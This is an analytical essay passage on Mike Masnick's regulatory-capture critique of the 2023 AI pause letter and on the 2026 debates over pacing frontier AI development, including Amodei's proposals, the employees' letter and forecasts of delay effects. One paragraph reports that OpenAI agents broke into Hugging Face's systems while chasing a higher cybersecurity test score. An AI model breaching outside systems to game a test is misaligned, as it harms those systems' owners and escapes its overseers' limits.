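For years, most heads of the richest technology companies played down talk of extinction, although their companies should have promoted it most if it were a good way to win favourable rules. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid. Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. In June 2023, Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. As late as 2024, Musk was the only serving head of a Big Tech company to say plainly that AI posed an existential risk.

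Companies also opposed binding rules when legislators proposed them. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt to make AI safety measures mandatory, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Big Tech invented the fear of extinction, but a weaker one to Masnick, whose target in May was OpenAI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all warned about extinction, and these specialised labs had the most to gain from rules written around the most advanced models. But in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI and with no product to protect, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

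Altman's later conduct is hard to explain with one motive. In June 2023, the technology writer John Gruber (2023) quoted a report in Time that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act that would have burdened the company. Gruber shared Masnick's suspicion and concluded that Altman wanted a law exempting "OpenAI and only OpenAI". The passage he quoted describes only a company trying to reduce its own burden, which is selfish but is not the same as trying to raise everyone's costs. By May 2025, Altman was warning senators that badly considered regulation could leave American AI "slowed down", as Fortune (2025) reported. A company set on using regulation to keep out competitors would have had little reason to change its message.

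In the autumn of 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a Saturday, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The industry was still not united. Nvidia's chief executive urged companies to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that laboratories use to train models, so it has an obvious interest in more training.

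### The charge against Amodei

Some people in government now share Masnick's suspicion. They direct it mainly at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who argued for new federal legislation in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei (2026) names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the laboratories, speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI, and control over the overall pace of development. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

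VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should have the power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

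This is almost exactly Masnick's compliance-cost argument. Sacks had for months accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to win favourable rules, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that he was repeating the claim. In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei replied that it was a "false choice" to say that power must either go to a chosen few through regulation or spread widely without it. He pointed out that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

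Whether Sacks is right depends on which models the law would cover. Auditors and resident evaluators cost money even for a small developer, so requiring them for every custom model would create the moat he describes. But Amodei presented his outline as legislation for "frontier AI", the most advanced systems, and Lawfare noted that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to reduce the hurdles for smaller companies outside the frontier. The waiting period and the power to block training would also affect leading laboratories most, including Amodei's own.

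Exempting small models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that exempted every small developer might protect competition but miss some of the danger, and Masnick offers no guidance on that choice in his 2023 posts.

Another part of Amodei's essay fits Masnick's description better than the legislation does. Amodei says he helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could lead its competitors to adopt safer habits, and he writes that this "works better if you are the leading company". He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and he says Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission. He may be sincere and even correct, but he is still asking the public to believe that safety improves when a particular company is winning. Masnick wrote similarly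 of powerful people who promise that they "have humanity's best interests in mind".

Dave Karpf made a related objection in a Tech Policy Press essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he noted that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" and asked whether the industry should police itself. Less than two weeks later, the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to do roughly that.

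The accord resembles the third step of Masnick's argument because it leaves the leading companies in charge of their own conduct, but it lacks the legal barrier to competitors that he predicted. VandeHei and Allen found on 2 December that Amodei's campaign had so far produced no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Masnick's alternative

Masnick has spent more effort since 2023 on saying what he would like to see instead. In December 2025, he and a group organised by the entrepreneur Alex Komoroske released the Resonant Computing Manifesto, a short statement about technology that serves its users. Techdirt's *Bring Back Innovation That Empowers, Rather Than Extracts* sets out its five principles:

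- **Private:** people decide how others use their data and the context around it.
- **Dedicated:** software works only for its user, with no hidden loyalty to the company that made it.
- **Plural:** no single organisation controls the digital spaces people live in.
- **Adaptable:** people can shape software to their own needs.
- **Prosocial:** technology helps people to connect and cooperate.

Masnick repeats his argument about Cambridge Analytica here nearly unchanged. He wrote that privacy means people control their own data, not that Zuckerberg "has to better protect your data". In a reply to a reader that appears to be his, he added that personal AI outside the control of big companies needs to be "a big part of the solution". The reply extends the idea of user control to AI, since the April post had shown only what it meant for data.

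The manifesto is less helpful on the dangers that worried the letter's signers. Software that works only for its user will also work for a user who wants to do harm, and the prosocial principle is an aspiration with no way to enforce it. Several Techdirt readers liked the principles but asked how anyone would put them into practice.

A blogger called gameboat applied Masnick's test of motives to the manifesto's drafters, who included three venture capitalists, several former Google employees and Masnick himself, a Bluesky board member. Masnick has an interest in decentralised technology succeeding, and he disclosed the board seat when he returned to the manifesto on Techdirt the following month. That interest does not make him wrong about decentralisation, any more than Altman's interest in OpenAI makes him wrong about the need for licences.

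Masnick is not hostile to AI itself. In February 2026, he described on Techdirt how he uses it to edit his posts but not to write them. As an experiment, he gave a model ten of his favourite articles, a style guide, a court ruling and a long prompt, and asked it for a draft. He judged the result "decent", with a weak ending, and thought fixing it would take about as long as writing the post himself. He concluded that AI was useful for helping people with their work but poor at doing it for them.

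When a reader called AI a fascist project, someone who appears to be Masnick replied that people can use it to "break free of giant tech companies". Masnick's own setup shows how hard that is, since he had used NotebookLM, a Google product, to combine three models' descriptions of his style.

Masnick has also sharply criticized AI companies. Spencer Greenhalgh, a blogger who regularly links to Masnick's work, lists two Techdirt posts about AI companies and national security. One headline compares Anthropic's statement to the "Department of War", the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, with a hostage note. The other mocks OpenAI's "red lines", its stated limits on how the government may use its models, as being written in the National Security Agency's language. Greenhalgh, who is much less keen on generative AI than Masnick, called the criticism of OpenAI "unsparing".

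In 2023, Masnick worried about companies using the government to gain power over everyone else. His argument didn't cover a government putting pressure on the companies, as in these headlines. A news search found no comment from him on later calls for a pause or a ban on advanced AI.

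## Did he argue that a pause could not work?

Masnick said little in 2023 about whether a pause could work, and he did not argue in his April post that it couldn't. The closest the post comes is a quote from Sasha Luccioni, who told Motherboard that the letter proposed a "very vague and ineffective" way of dealing with hypothetical harms. She meant that the proposal would do little good, not that nobody could carry it out.

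Masnick himself commented on this only once, in a late May Techdirt post about Sam Altman's testimony. He wrote that the success of open-source developers was partly why he doubted the "AI Doomers", who he said wanted to empower a few elite people who think it "somehow possible to stop AI tech from advancing". He didn't explain why he thought this was impossible. He had just quoted the leaked Google memo, so he presumably thought too many people already had the technology for anyone to stop it.

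That remark covers much more than the pause letter proposed. The signatories wanted a six-month halt to one kind of training run while other research continued. Someone could believe that nobody can stop AI from advancing and still think a handful of companies could delay their next models by six months.

The remark is also in tension with the rest of the post. Masnick feared that a licensing law would shield OpenAI from open-source rivals, but it could do that only if the government had real power over who trains advanced models. Both claims can be true if a law burdens the start-ups that obey it without halting the technology worldwide. But such a law could also slow the largest American laboratories, which were the letter's main target.

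### Why a pause is hard to keep

Other critics made the argument that Masnick's remark depends on. Mollman (2023) collected several of their comments in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the matter "sort of a collective action problem". Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI start-up Cohere, said the pause was "not plausibly implementable". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google to warn about AI, thought the research would happen in China instead.

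One difficulty is deciding what counts as "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute suggested measuring the computation used in training, which inspectors could at least count. But more computation doesn't always mean a more powerful model. Suppose GPT-4 took 100 units of computation and the limit is 100. If researchers find a method that needs half as much for the same result, they can train a stronger model than GPT-4 with 60 units. Developers can also extend a model after training it, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-4 plug-ins less than two weeks after release.

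The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but did not say how to verify it. A laboratory that was between training runs could announce a pause without giving anything up, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

Verification matters because each laboratory has a reason to cheat. The problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. In this example, the invented scores show how well two laboratories do, with higher numbers being better:

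| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A trains** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B each do better if both pause than if both train. But A gains a point by training whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both train.

A penalty can change this. If inspectors catch a cheating laboratory with probability *p* and fine it *c* points, it loses *p* × *c* points on average. Pausing is the better choice when that loss exceeds the one point gained by cheating. With a fine of four points, the chance of being caught must be more than one in four. Deterrence therefore requires both inspections and fines. The signatories called for a government moratorium as a fallback but specified neither inspections nor penalties.

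The example also assumes that both laboratories would prefer a joint pause to a race, but a chief executive who sees no danger in the next model might not.

### Large training runs as a choke point

The best reply to Masnick's remark came from a supporter of the letter, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He agreed that there was almost no hope of controlling a model like Meta's Llama once it was "in the wild", so he wanted to act earlier, during training. Training a large model is slow and expensive, and requires specialised equipment, expertise and good data. He thought a rogue group would find every other step much easier.

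This weakens the evidence Masnick relied on, since the open-source developers had started from Meta's model. Their success showed that a model is hard to control after its release, which if anything strengthens the case for acting before then. It did not show that hobbyists could train a successor to GPT-4.

A choke point is less useful if competitors abroad are close behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei writing in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-month pause by American companies alone could use up at least half that lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) still thought the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he agreed with Amodei that it had other ways to slow China down.

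Mowshowitz conceded in 2023 that long-term government enforcement might be a dystopian nightmare and lock in the current winners. He didn't count this against the first six months because he assumed the government would not enforce them. That assumption was too generous to the letter, which called for governments to impose a moratorium if the pause could not be enacted quickly.

His concession is close to Masnick's main worry about AI regulation. Stricter enforcement makes a pause more likely to hold, but it also gives more power to the enforcers and perhaps to the leading companies. Masnick never connected these two problems, although doing so could have made his case much stronger.

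Mowshowitz did not expect the pause itself to achieve much. OpenAI could keep collecting data and improving its techniques, then train a better GPT-5 six months later. He valued the pause "almost entirely" as a symbol and a precedent, because laboratories that had cooperated once would find it easier to do so again when the danger was greater. To answer him, a critic has to show that the pause would not have led to later cooperation, not just that six months is too short.

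### What happened to the letter

The AI labs did not pause. In June 2023, Elon Musk told a technology conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on the record.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder who organised the letter, had not expected the companies to stop either. Six months after the letter, he told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom", so "no company can pause alone". He still considered the letter a success because it had made voicing alarm about AI socially acceptable. He cited US Senate hearings and Britain's plans for an AI safety summit as signs of its influence.

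Tegmark was judging his own campaign, and ChatGPT's popularity might have brought executives before the Senate anyway. The outcome is good evidence that the laboratories were unwilling to stop voluntarily in 2023. It is much weaker evidence of whether governments could have made them stop, since none imposed the moratorium.

After Meta released Llama 2, Tegmark was asked about the dangers of open models and said that "dangerous technology should not be open source". This gave Masnick's supporters a reason for concern, because Masnick had worried that alarm about AI would lead to restrictions on these models.

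In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for rejecting the 2023 proposal. He wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then" because researchers could not have used the time well. The models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive people in significant ways. He compared studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought that models could teach researchers a great deal and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

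### The employees' letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people at AI labs wanted a way to slow down. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a company could pause alone after all, at least for a while and after a serious failure of its own.

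Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, at the end of that month. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world still lacked the "technical and governance tools" to slow down together.

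In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He reproduced an early tally of 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of its staff) and 350 at OpenAI (3.3%). Both companies endorsed the letter.

The employees' letter shows much greater willingness, but it also supports part of Masnick's doubt. More than three years after he expressed it, people building the most advanced models agreed that nobody yet had a way to slow them all down. They thought governments and researchers could develop one, while he had written as if the whole idea were fanciful. Even Mowshowitz said that before the Hugging Face breach he would have opposed forcing laboratories to slow down, partly because the available tools were poor.

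Antitrust law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors. In 2023, Mowshowitz rejected the claim that companies could not legally agree to a pause. But Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the 2026 letter, expected antitrust problems. Amodei also wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The US government had already shown that it could hold back a finished model. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases are evidence that governments can enforce limits on access to models, but they don't involve limits on training. Customers notice immediately when a company withdraws a product, but a training run can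 continue out of sight.

To address the verification problem, Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, with roughly the same access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea in September and has since begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei. They could detect a secret training run, but only at a company that lets them in.

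*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September. Their signatures are further evidence of willingness, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no penalty that would change its incentives.

### A six-week delay and its effect

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic pushed the start back at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where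 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether outsiders could tell this pause from "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That might happen, but it is a poor substitute for inspection. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised a similar concern about earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

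Even a genuine delay may have little effect on the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is low because Anthropic is putting off one training run while its other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the estimate was slightly too low.

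The forecasters expected more from Amodei's proposed waiting period before companies use each new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
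| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research | Lifland |

These estimates are uncertain, and since they come from the same model, they don't independently confirm one another. But the mechanism is simple. During the wait, researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Repeating the wait for every model has more effect than delaying a single training run, but Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would still not provide the year or two he hopes for.

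The same mechanism counts against the 2023 proposal, which also left most research free to continue. The letter's pause might have been possible but still made little difference to the pace of AI. This criticism is much closer to Luccioni's "ineffective" than to Masnick's remark about stopping the technology. Lifland reaches the opposite conclusion to Masnick's. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress.

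The forecasts also leave out the benefit Anthropic said it was seeking. If six weeks of security work prevents someone from stealing the next model's weights, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.
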